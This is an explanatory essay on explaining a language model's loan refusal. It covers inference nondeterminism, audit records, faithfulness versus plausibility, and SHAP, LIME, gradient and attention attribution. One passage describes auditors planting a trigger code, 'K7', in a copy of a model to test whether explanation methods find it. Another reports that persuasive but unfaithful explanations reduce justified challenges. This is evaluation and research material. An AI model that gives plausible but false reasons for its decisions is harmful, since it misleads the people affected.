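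A model can have a single parameter and explain nothing, so the house-price formula isn't readable just because it has two parameters instead of 8 billion. Suppose the bank wrote down last year's decisions as a string of ones and zeros, put "0." in front, and used the resulting number (0.0110…, say) as a model's only parameter. To find the decision on applicant number 3, a clerk would look up the third digit after the decimal point. The model would reproduce every decision correctly but give no reason for any of them.

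A points table with 10,000 labelled rows might be quite easy to explain to one person, because perhaps a dozen rows apply to her and the labels identify them. So how easily a decision can be explained depends on what each parameter stands for and how it combines with the others, as well as on how many there are. The number still matters to a supervisor, who has to understand all 10,000 rows, and it matters more if the rows interact.

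The authority's classification is similar. PPC Land describes a spectrum from small rule systems, regressions and decision trees, through larger versions that take extra work to make transparent, to opaque models, for which no available technique recovers the relationship between input and output. Additional techniques can sometimes make neural networks partly transparent. An organisation that wants to use an opaque model has to determine before deployment whether it can meet its duty to explain, and this question is pressing for a bank with a transformer.

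### The same file, a different answer

In practice, the same parameters can produce different outputs from the same file, but any explanation of Brandt's refusal depends on the result being stable.

The obvious cause is sampling, the random draw of the next token. Programs control it with a setting called temperature. They divide the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token. At zero the program picks that token, yet verdicts still varied when *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models that grade other models' answers. With GPT-4o-mini, 13.3% of repeated verdicts flipped at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% at zero. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and at zero the verdict on one of the 29 questions still flipped half the time.

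Most of what remains comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) shows that the order varies mainly because a server processes requests from many users together, in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The common explanation, that the parts of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce exactly the same outputs. Brandt's score could therefore depend very slightly on how many other people were using the server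 when the bank sent her file.

Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When he used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

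For a decision that depends on one token, rounding matters only if the two scores are nearly equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran the same texts through a very small model, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 changed, and in all of those the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. A lead of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.51. Larger shifts are possible. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run put "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a point. The lead in scores moved by about 0.12. Brandt's lead of 0.8 is well above that. The applicant with only a missed payment has a lead of 0.2, and a bank would want to measure the variation in its own model before telling him that the result was certain.

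The problem is worse if the model writes a chain of thought first, because one changed token near the beginning can redirect the rest of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the accuracy a lot, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about 1 point. But a stable average can hide changes in individual cases, which a person like Brandt would care about. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), sending a model the same requests in a different order changed about 6% of its answers on those 500 problems from right to wrong or the reverse.

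The format in which the computer stores numbers also affects a model's output. Two common formats, BF16 and FP16, both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared them on the same hardware at a temperature of zero. Repeated runs within one format gave identical outputs, but between formats 49% to 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. With one model, 19% of the final answers to school mathematics problems changed between right and wrong. An auditor who ran the bank's model in the other format might fail to reproduce a decision that the bank had recorded honestly.

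*LLM Output Drift* (2025) considers a bank that has to show regulators that identical customers get identical decisions. It reports that two small models did so at a temperature of zero, while a model with 120 billion parameters failed in every configuration, and it advises banks to choose their models accordingly. That advice seems premature. It rests on 16 runs per condition, and 44% of such tests would miss a flip that happens once in 20 runs. He's model was about twice as large and became perfectly repeatable with different software, so size is probably not the obstacle.

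### What the bank has to record

To reconstruct Brandt's decision later, the bank should save at least:

- the exact text that the model received, including the closing instruction;
- the version of the model, with a digital fingerprint of its parameter file, and the number format;
- the scores for "refuse" and "approve", the threshold and the outcome;
- if the program samples or the model reasons first, the temperature, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) and everything the model wrote.

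An exact replay requires much more than the seed, which *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls "necessary but insufficient". The paper also lists the versions of the software and drivers, the type and number of processors, the order in which requests arrived and the batches that the server formed. A bank that rents a model over the internet can't record most of this, because the model runs on someone else's server.

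*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing a result doesn't require an identical rerun of the model, as long as the organisation keeps the input, the checks it applied and the result it adopted. That seems right for Brandt's bank. If it saved the scores of 5.1 and 4.3, it can show how it reached 0.69 even if a rerun gives 0.68. But everyone then has to trust the bank's files. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a record to be chronological and tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it would show.

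The AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these logs must be kept for at least six months. CK's dispute over a ten-euro phone contract lasted more than five years.

### What open weights allow

Publishing the parameters lets people outside the company run experiments, although it doesn't explain a decision. He, Yuan and Du all used models whose weights anyone can download. If Brandt's bank used such a model unaltered and told her the instruction and threshold it applied, a consumer organisation could run her file with a clean card record, then with a different name or street, then do the same with a thousand invented applicants. It wouldn't need the bank's permission or a court order. But a changed score proves little until the tester knows how much the score varies when the file stays the same.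 *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* dealt with this by running every text alone twice before comparing it with the batch.

The AI Act gives developers an incentive to publish their models' weights. Under Article 53, a developer doesn't have to prepare documentation for authorities or for companies that build on its model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks. Outside testers benefit because they can do far more with the weights than with a document that states how many there are. The public weights would help Brandt less if her bank had trained the model further on its own past loans, because the bank would then have used a different model to refuse her.

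## Faithful and plausible explanations, and how the difference is measured

An outside tester can find out how the model behaves by rerunning Brandt's file. To judge the letter the bank sends Brandt, the tester also has to know what makes an explanation good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

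The bank could send Brandt a letter with both qualities, either one or neither:

| What the bank writes | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| You missed a credit-card payment last year. With a clean record, you would have got the loan. | Yes | Yes |
| You have been in your job for only five months. With six years there, you would have got the loan. | No | Yes |
| You missed a credit-card payment last year. It counted less against you because you are also new in your job. | Yes | No |
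| Your application arrived on a Tuesday. | No | No |

The bank's reruns support the letter about the clean record and contradict the one about the job, but both sound equally plausible because lenders do worry about short employment. The letter saying that the missed payment counted for less because Brandt is new in her job is also true, but people might take it for a mistake, since most expect a second weakness to make the first one worse. The Tuesday letter cites the day of the week, which the model never received.

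Even the best of these letters leaves out Brandt's income, her rent and nearly all of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong about some inputs. Researchers can always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful, as they have done many times. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. For Brandt, the most important region is the one around her own file.

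*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal. Brandt's goal might be to get the loan next time, or to find out whether the bank made a mistake.

### Why approval is not evidence of faithfulness

The bank can't find out which of its letters are accurate by asking a panel of customers, because someone who sees the payment letter and the job letter, but not the reruns, can't tell which of them reflects the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation. The panel can judge only plausibility, meaning whether the stated reason seems like a good one for refusing a loan.

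Comparing the letters with explanations written by experts has the same flaw. If the model had reacted to the name of Brandt's street, an expert would still have cited the missed payment, and a correct explanation that mentioned the street would have scored badly.

Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't help much, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

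Plausibility ratings can also be so high that they don't distinguish between explanations. For *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated 80 explanations from language models, some produced before and some after training meant to align the models' explanations with their decisions. The average scores were 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3. The paper rightly treats these ratings as a check on readability, not faithfulness.

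Ratings also depend on who gives them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. They also object to scoring explanations against a single human example, because people often explain the same decision in different ways.

### Removing the cited evidence

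A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. Many tests remove the evidence that an explanation cites and measure how the output changes. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = p(whole file) − p(file without the cited evidence)

sufficiency = p(whole file) − p(file with only the cited evidence)

where p is the probability of "refuse". If the cited evidence really produced the refusal, the probability should fall a lot without it and very little when nothing else remains. A faithful explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

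| Evidence cited | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.69 − 0.40 = 0.29 | 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14 |
| Short employment | 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14 | 0.69 − 0.40 = 0.29 |
| Both | 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 | 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 |

The missed payment scores better than the short employment on both measures. The numbers mirror each other only because the file contains just two unfavourable facts, so removing one leaves only the other. Citing both facts gives the best scores, but a letter that cited the whole file would also have a perfect sufficiency of 0. A tester therefore has to limit how much evidence an explanation may cite.

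Scoring pieces of evidence separately assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. Brandt's two facts do not contribute independently. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.49, but the drops from removing each one alone add up to only 0.43.

The assumption can fail much more badly than that. Suppose another applicant has a missed payment and an unpaid court debt. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95 for his file, 0.93 if the tester removes either fact, and 0.20 without both. The missed payment then has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which makes it look irrelevant, and a sufficiency of 0.02, which makes it look like almost the whole explanation. Both numbers are correct, because each fact was enough for a refusal on its own and removing one made hardly any difference.

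The result also depends on how the tester removes the evidence. Brandt's bank replaced the missed payment with a clean credit-card record. Deleting the line instead would leave a file with no card history, which might reasonably count against the applicant too. If the model gave that file a probability of 0.62, the comprehensiveness of the missed payment would be 0.07 instead of 0.29. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of a replacement as an unresolved difficulty for methods that score parts of the input.

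This problem is worse for tests of sufficiency. Brandt's bank kept the rest of her page and changed only her time in the job. Keeping nothing but the missed payment would leave a one-line loan application with no name, income or amount. The model has probably never seen anything like it in training, so its answer might reflect the strange text more than the missed payment. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that models sometimes refuse to answer when researchers alter the input.

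In other cases, a language model may keep predicting the same sentiment for a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation citing those words would look unfaithful. It's hard to be sure that it is, because the model may have used the words when they were present and guessed once they were gone.

Even removing a comma can change a model's output. Before drawing conclusions from a fall of 0.29, a tester should make some edits of about the same length that shouldn't affect the decision, such as rewording the sentence about savings, and see how far the probability moves. If it moves by only 0.01 or 0.02, the missed payment clearly matters, but if it moves by 0.2, the fall of 0.29 is weak evidence that it does.

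A removal test also checks only which evidence the explanation cites. If the bank wrote that the missed payment had counted in Brandt's favour, the comprehensiveness would still be 0.29.

### Comparing explanations with each other

Some tests look for inconsistencies between explanations. If the bank changed Brandt's rent by 10 euros and the probability stayed at 0.69, the stated reason shouldn't switch from her payment to her job. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the prediction assumption, that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. In their view, the tests are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it. A bank that sent every applicant the letter about short employment would be consistent even if employment played no part in its decisions. The tests are also hard to apply to text, which has no obvious equivalent of a very small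 change in a number. Adding one word to "has missed a payment" can reverse its meaning, to "has never missed a payment".

Researchers can also test an explanation method on two models that make the same decisions. If the method explains them differently, it counts as unfaithful under the model assumption, which is that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful, because a stored list of last year's decisions would match the bank's model on all of those cases without any reasoning.

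### Planting a cause

Nobody can check whether any of these tests has given the right result, because nobody knows the true explanation of the decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cause in a model and seeing whether an explanation method finds it.

An auditor could, for example, copy the bank's model and train the copy further on invented loan files. Some of these files contain the reference code K7, and all of those are refused, regardless of what else they contain. The auditor then adds the code to 1,000 files that the copy approves. If the copy now refuses 980 of them, the code must have caused those refusals, because nothing else changed, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. If an explanation method attributes 700 of the refusals to the applicant's income instead, those 700 explanations are unfaithful, even if they sound plausible.

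The auditor also needs files without the code. Otherwise, a method that always blamed the reference code would get full marks.

This kind of test works only if the model uses the planted cause in the way the auditor thinks. Training might have taught the copy to refuse any file with an unfamiliar code, in which case "K7" would be only part of the true explanation. Planted causes also tend to be crude. A method might easily find a code that overrides everything else but miss how a missed payment and short employment combine. Because the auditor has tested an altered copy, a good result is a reason to trust the explanation method in general, but it doesn't establish that the bank's letter to Brandt was correct.

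### Predicting the model from the explanation

Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. In the simplest test, which Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, observers see the input and the explanation and must predict the model's decision without access to the model. This is too easy if the explanation states the decision, as in "We refused your loan because". In a harder version, observers predict the model's decisions on related inputs.

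Suppose one observer reads the letter about Brandt's payment and another reads the letter about her job. Both have to predict what the model would do with altered versions of her file. They would probably answer as follows:

| Altered file | Model's decision | Prediction from the payment letter | Prediction from the job letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, six years in the job | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
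| Clean record, five months in the job | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Clean record, six years in the job | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The payment letter leads to three correct predictions and the job letter to one. The comparison should also include an observer who has read neither letter, because an explanation deserves credit only for improving on what people can predict without it. Anyone with common sense would expect the model to approve the file with no unfavourable facts.

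Simulatability suits the law rather well. An observer will predict correctly only if the explanation is accurate enough to rely on and clear enough to use, and European law requires both. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. But because it combines the two, we can't tell from a poor score whether a letter was false or merely confusing.

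A good score can also be misleading. If nearly all the applicants in the test who missed a payment also had a high rent, a letter that gave high rent as the reason would lead to good predictions even if the model ignored rent. To detect this, the tester has to include applicants with a high rent and no missed payments. That gets harder as the file gets longer, because more facts might occur together. Successful predictions also don't establish that the explanation describes the computation inside the model, only that it predicts the model's behaviour. Behaviour may be what matters, though, to an applicant who wants to know whether a corrected record would get her the loan.

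### Whether the measures agree

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency results conflicted for the applicant with the court debt, although the calculations were correct. Such conflicts are unavoidable, because a fact can be enough for a refusal without being necessary for it. An explanation might also do well in a removal test but badly in a simulatability test because readers couldn't follow it.

Sun proposes a framework for testing how reliable existing faithfulness measures are for chains of thought, and argues that no single measure is sufficient for all tasks and applications. Plausibility is an even less dependable guide to faithfulness. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models gave explanations that were both more faithful and closer to human reasons, but one prompting method brought the explanations closer to human reasons while making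 them less faithful.

A single score for "explanation quality" would therefore be of little use to a court. For Brandt's letter, a tester could report the two removal scores, the replacement text, the effect of harmless edits, and how well people predicted the model's decisions on related files. If these results conflicted, the court would at least know what the conflict was about.

### What convincing explanations do to people

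Unfaithful explanations would do less harm if people could tell good explanations from bad ones. Recent experiments suggest that people have trouble doing this, although most of the experiments concern wrong answers rather than false accounts of how a model reached an answer.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took the correct answer and one wrong answer from each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. The language model GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of the 200 answers. Participants rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Each answer got five ratings in each of these three conditions,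 for a total of 3,000. The researchers compared these with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument.

Arguments in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points in one set of questions and 0.45 in the other, but lowered the average rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. Correct answers were still rated higher than wrong ones, but their lead shrank from between 1.7 and 2 points to about 1 point in each set. For one of the two sets, the overall shift in ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

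GPT-4o wrote these arguments on request for whichever answer it was given, so they did not explain its own decisions. That limits what the experiment can show about faithfulness. But the setup resembles a bank making a decision with one system and then asking a language model to write a convincing letter about it.

Trust in an explanation depends on its presentation as well as its content. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 participants AI recommendations, some correct with an ordinary explanation and others wrong with an explanation designed to persuade. The participants reported nearly the same trust in both. The most successful misleading explanations resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning typical of the field. Misleading explanations worked best in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business, and less well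 in mathematics and law. Participants who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI were the most susceptible.

When participants repeatedly caught misleading explanations, their trust gradually fell. A loan applicant usually gets only one letter from the bank, so she has little chance to learn this way.

It may help to present both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answer was correct without being able to verify it. Reasoning traces, summaries of them and explanations written afterwards could all make wrong answers harder to detect. An explanation that covered both the answer's merits and its weaknesses produced the least false trust, and participants still detected errors well. However, Palta and colleagues found that when people read arguments on both sides, their ratings of correct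 answers fell by 0.75 and 0.65 points, while their ratings of wrong answers hardly changed.

These participants were judging answers to questions, whereas Brandt has to decide whether to challenge a decision about herself. An experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin is closer to her situation. According to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

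On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with the explanation of the result.

A general account of how an AI system works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the result did. Such an account contains nothing about the person's own case, so she can't use it to judge whether an appeal would succeed. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

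Fewer appeals are not necessarily bad, since someone who understands a correct decision can avoid the cost of a hopeless challenge. The participants were only imagining the case, so real litigants might behave differently. Even those given an explanation were, on average, slightly above the middle of the scale for appealing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the UK, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. The press release contains no information on whether the explanations were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people respond differently to true and false ones.

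### How a false explanation can prevent a justified challenge

Suppose Brandt paid her credit-card bill on time, but the card company recorded the payment as missed. If the bank sends her the payment letter, she will see the mistake immediately. She can get the record corrected, and the model will then approve the loan.

If the bank sends Brandt the job letter, she has nothing to dispute, because she really has been in the job for only five months. She might sensibly wait and apply again later, but with the false entry still in her file, the bank would refuse her even after six years in the job. She would have planned around an unfaithful explanation, which Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that nobody can safely act on.

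She might even have been better off with no explanation. If the Dublin result carries over to bank customers, a refusal without reasons would have left her more inclined to object, and a review might have uncovered the error. A silly reason, such as the day of the week, would probably have made her suspicious too. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes its explanation.

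This matters because European law gives people an explanation largely so that they can contest the decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* says that letting people contest court decisions helps to correct errors and also respects their dignity. A considerate letter with a false explanation might make Brandt feel respected, but it would leave the error in her file. It probably wouldn't respect her dignity either, because the bank would be giving her a reason that wasn't the real one.

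To establish whether a bank's explanations are true, a supervisory authority would have to compare the bank's letters with reruns of the files. A low number of complaints or a favourable customer survey would not establish this. Complaints might fall if the bank switched to more persuasive letters, even if its decisions and explanations were no better.

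## Scoring the parts of the input: SHAP, LIME, gradients and attention

Each of the bank's possible letters to Brandt named one or two facts as the reason. To pick those facts, a company can use an attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to one output. The scores look a lot like a points table, which the bank's model doesn't have. The Dutch draft guidance accepts that extra techniques can make some neural networks partly transparent, and attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME are among the most widely used of these techniques.

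### LIME: a simple formula near one file

LIME comes from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. It never looks inside the model. It imitates the model's behaviour around one file with a formula short enough to read:

1. Split the file into parts, such as words, sentences or facts.
2. Make many copies of the file in which a random selection of parts is missing or replaced.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of "refuse".
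4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Find the linear formula that fits the recorded probabilities with the smallest weighted squared error. Its coefficients are the scores.

With Brandt's two unfavourable facts there are only four possible copies, and the bank has already run them. Suppose each replaced fact halves a copy's weight, so that the original counts 1, the copies with one fact replaced count 0.5 each, and the copy with both replaced counts 0.25. The best fit is then

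probability of "refuse" ≈ 0.23 + 0.31 × (missed payment) + 0.16 × (short employment)

where each bracket is 1 if the fact is in the file and 0 if it isn't. For Brandt the formula gives 0.70, slightly more than the model's 0.69. Palikhe and colleagues count this among LIME's weaknesses, since the contributions don't have to add up to the model's actual output.

Halving the weight for each replaced fact was an arbitrary choice, because nothing about the applicant or the model determines which rule is right. A different rule can change the scores a lot. The applicant with a missed payment and an unpaid court debt had a refusal probability of 0.95 with both facts, 0.93 with either one and 0.20 with neither. LIME gives each fact a score of 0.26 with the halving rule. Dividing the weight by ten for each replaced fact lowers the score to 0.08, because the formula then gives almost no weight to the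 copy with neither fact.

### SHAP: sharing out the probability

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, scores facts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who may have helped or hindered each other. Here the players are the facts, and the winnings are the difference between Brandt's refusal probability, 0.69, and the 0.20 for a file with neither unfavourable fact.

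The method adds the facts to the clean file one at a time and notes how much each one raises the probability. Since the rise depends on which fact comes first, it averages over all the orders:

| Order | Missed payment adds | Short employment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payment first | 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 | 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14 |
| Employment first | 0.69 − 0.40 = 0.29 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.17 |

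The general formula for the score of part j is

Φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of parts, S runs through every possible set of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in that set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before j. With two facts it is always one half.

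The scores of 0.32 and 0.17 add up to 0.49, the difference between 0.69 and 0.20. Shapley values always account for the whole difference, a property known as completeness or efficiency. A bank that has to justify a number to a regulator will naturally like this property.

Exact scores take a lot of computation. A file with n parts has 2^n possible sets of parts, so 20 sentences require 1,048,576 runs of the model. At a tenth of a second per run, that takes about 29 hours for one applicant. Scoring every word of Brandt's page exactly would be impossible, so programs estimate the scores from a sample of the sets.

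### What the file says when a fact is missing

Before it can calculate anything, SHAP needs a text for the file without the missed payment. So far the bank has put in a clean credit-card record, and six years in the job in place of the short employment. Another analyst might put in a card so new that no payment has fallen due, and a permanent post in the civil service. Suppose the model then responds as follows:

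| Unfavourable facts left in the file | Clean record, six years in the job | New card, civil-service post |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Missed payment alone | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Short employment alone | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Score of the missed payment** | **0.32** | **0.07** |
| **Score of the short employment** | **0.17** | **0.42** |

In the second column, the missed payment adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.09 if it comes second, for an average of 0.07. The short employment adds 0.40 or 0.44, for an average of 0.42. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same, and the scores still sum to 0.49, but now the short employment is by far the more important fact.

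Neither analyst made a mistake. One compared Brandt with an established employee who always pays her card bill, and the other with a civil servant who has hardly used a card. The explanation "Your missed payment counted most" is therefore incomplete, and an honest letter would also have to state whom Brandt was compared with.

American lenders already face a version of this problem because Regulation B's official interpretations let them compare an applicant either with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants. For a model like Brandt's, the two comparisons might well give different principal reasons.

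SHAP software usually fills the gaps with values from many other people's files and averages the outputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe two common ways of doing this. The interventional version, which the most widely used software package calculates, draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of what the remaining parts are. It can therefore create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The observational version avoids this by drawing only from people who share the remaining facts, but it can give a score to a fact that the model never used. For example, if people who are new in their jobs tend to miss more payments, employment gets a score even in a model that uses only payment history.

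### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Calculating gradients takes little computation, because the software that trains neural networks can do it for all the inputs at once. But this only works for inputs that can change by small amounts.

Pretend for a moment that Brandt's facts were dials, with m running from 0 for a clean record to 1 for her missed payment, and s from 0 for six years in the job to 1 for five months. This formula reproduces all four of the model's original leads for "refuse":

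lead = −1.4 + 1.6m + 1.0s − 0.4ms

In Brandt's file, both dials are at 1. Turning m slightly changes the lead at a rate of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and turning s slightly changes it at a rate of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. These plain gradients add up to 1.8, but the two facts together raised the lead by 2.2, from −1.4 to 0.8. The totals differ because the gradients describe only small changes around the file as it stands.

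Gradients of the probability can be more misleading. At a lead of 5, the probability of "refuse" is 0.993, and a small change in any fact would barely alter it. Every fact would then have a gradient near zero, including the facts that made the probability so high.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, deal with this by averaging the slope along the whole way from a baseline b to the actual input x:

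IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, both inputs change together from their values in the clean file to their values in Brandt's. The average slope is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 for the missed payment and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the short employment, which add up to 2.2. In this small example, they are also the Shapley values of the lead.

The method's inventors justified it with axioms, which *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* summarises. One is that a feature must get a score of zero if the output doesn't depend on it. Another, implementation invariance, is that two networks must get the same scores if they give the same output for every input. Rearranging the hidden units in the bank's model without changing its outputs would therefore leave Brandt's scores the same.

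Retraining a model can change the scores. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found that the scores from networks trained on the same data with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. The axiom doesn't apply here because the networks, though equally good, weren't identical. If the same happens with language models, a bank that retrains its model might start giving different reasons without noticing any change in accuracy.

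Words can't be varied continuously, so the usual solution is to move the embedding vectors, for instance from the vector for a blank token to the vector for "missed", and then add up the scores of all the vector's entries. Halfway along, the model is processing a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Using a blank token is also a choice about what to put in place of the missing text, and it raises the same problems as other such choices.

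### Attention weights

A transformer already calculates attention weights, which look like importance scores. Someone explaining the decision could colour each word of Brandt's file by the weight it gets at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

The first difficulty is choosing which attention weights to show. A model with 32 blocks and 32 heads per block has 1,024 sets of them at the last position alone. A large weight can have a small effect, because the head multiplies it by a value vector. If "payment" has a weight of 0.6 and its value would add 0.1 to the lead for "refuse" at full weight, it contributes 0.06. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value that would add 3 contributes 0.3, five times as much. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word helped or harmed the applicant.

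By the later blocks, the vector at "payment" may also contain information from "never", so a high weight on "payment" could mean that the model used the fact that Brandt had never missed a payment.

Researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019. They examined text classifiers that had an attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads words one after another. The attention weights often didn't match the importance of words as measured by gradients or by leaving words out. For many texts, they could also substitute very different weights and get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights go with the same output, neither can be the explanation.

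Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to reach similar predictions with different attention, with much more success on some tasks than others. On some tasks, fixing all the weights at the same value did little harm, so attention couldn't have explained much there. They also pointed out that a decision may have more than one acceptable explanation.

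Both sides have a point, but a bank would have to test the weights against the model's behaviour before citing them to Brandt, and it could then cite the test results instead.

### Words are not facts

So far we have treated Brandt's missed payment as a single item, but the model receives tokens, and no single token in "has missed a payment" expresses that fact. Splitting the fact's score between "missed" and "payment" produces two numbers that are hard to interpret separately, so the reader has to recombine them.

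Deleting tokens also changes what the rest of the sentence means. Removing "never" from "has never missed a payment" puts a false accusation in the file instead of just leaving out information. Removing "missed" leaves "has never a payment", so the scores depend partly on how the model processes ungrammatical text.

Repetition causes a less obvious problem. Suppose Brandt's file mentions the missed payment twice, once in the card record and once in a summary, and the model reacts the same way to one mention as to two. The Shapley calculation now has three parts, and it gives each mention 0.165 and the short employment 0.16. The missed payment previously scored nearly twice as high as the short employment. Now it appears as two entries that each score about the same as the short employment, only because the bank recorded it twice. Grouping the two mentions before the calculation would restore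 the scores to 0.32 for the missed payment and 0.17 for the short employment.

Someone therefore has to decide what counts as one fact, and it matters who does. The analyst should also keep the closing instruction fixed. If the request to answer "approve" or "refuse" were removed, the model might write a summary of Brandt's finances instead, and the analysis would rank the instruction as the most important part of her application.

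A model that writes a chain of thought produces its final word from both the file and its own reasoning text. An attribution method might then give a high score to a sentence the model wrote itself, such as "the applicant is therefore a high risk". To be useful to an applicant, the scores would have to measure the influence of each part of the file, which means generating the reasoning again for every altered copy of the file.

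### Same scores, different decisions

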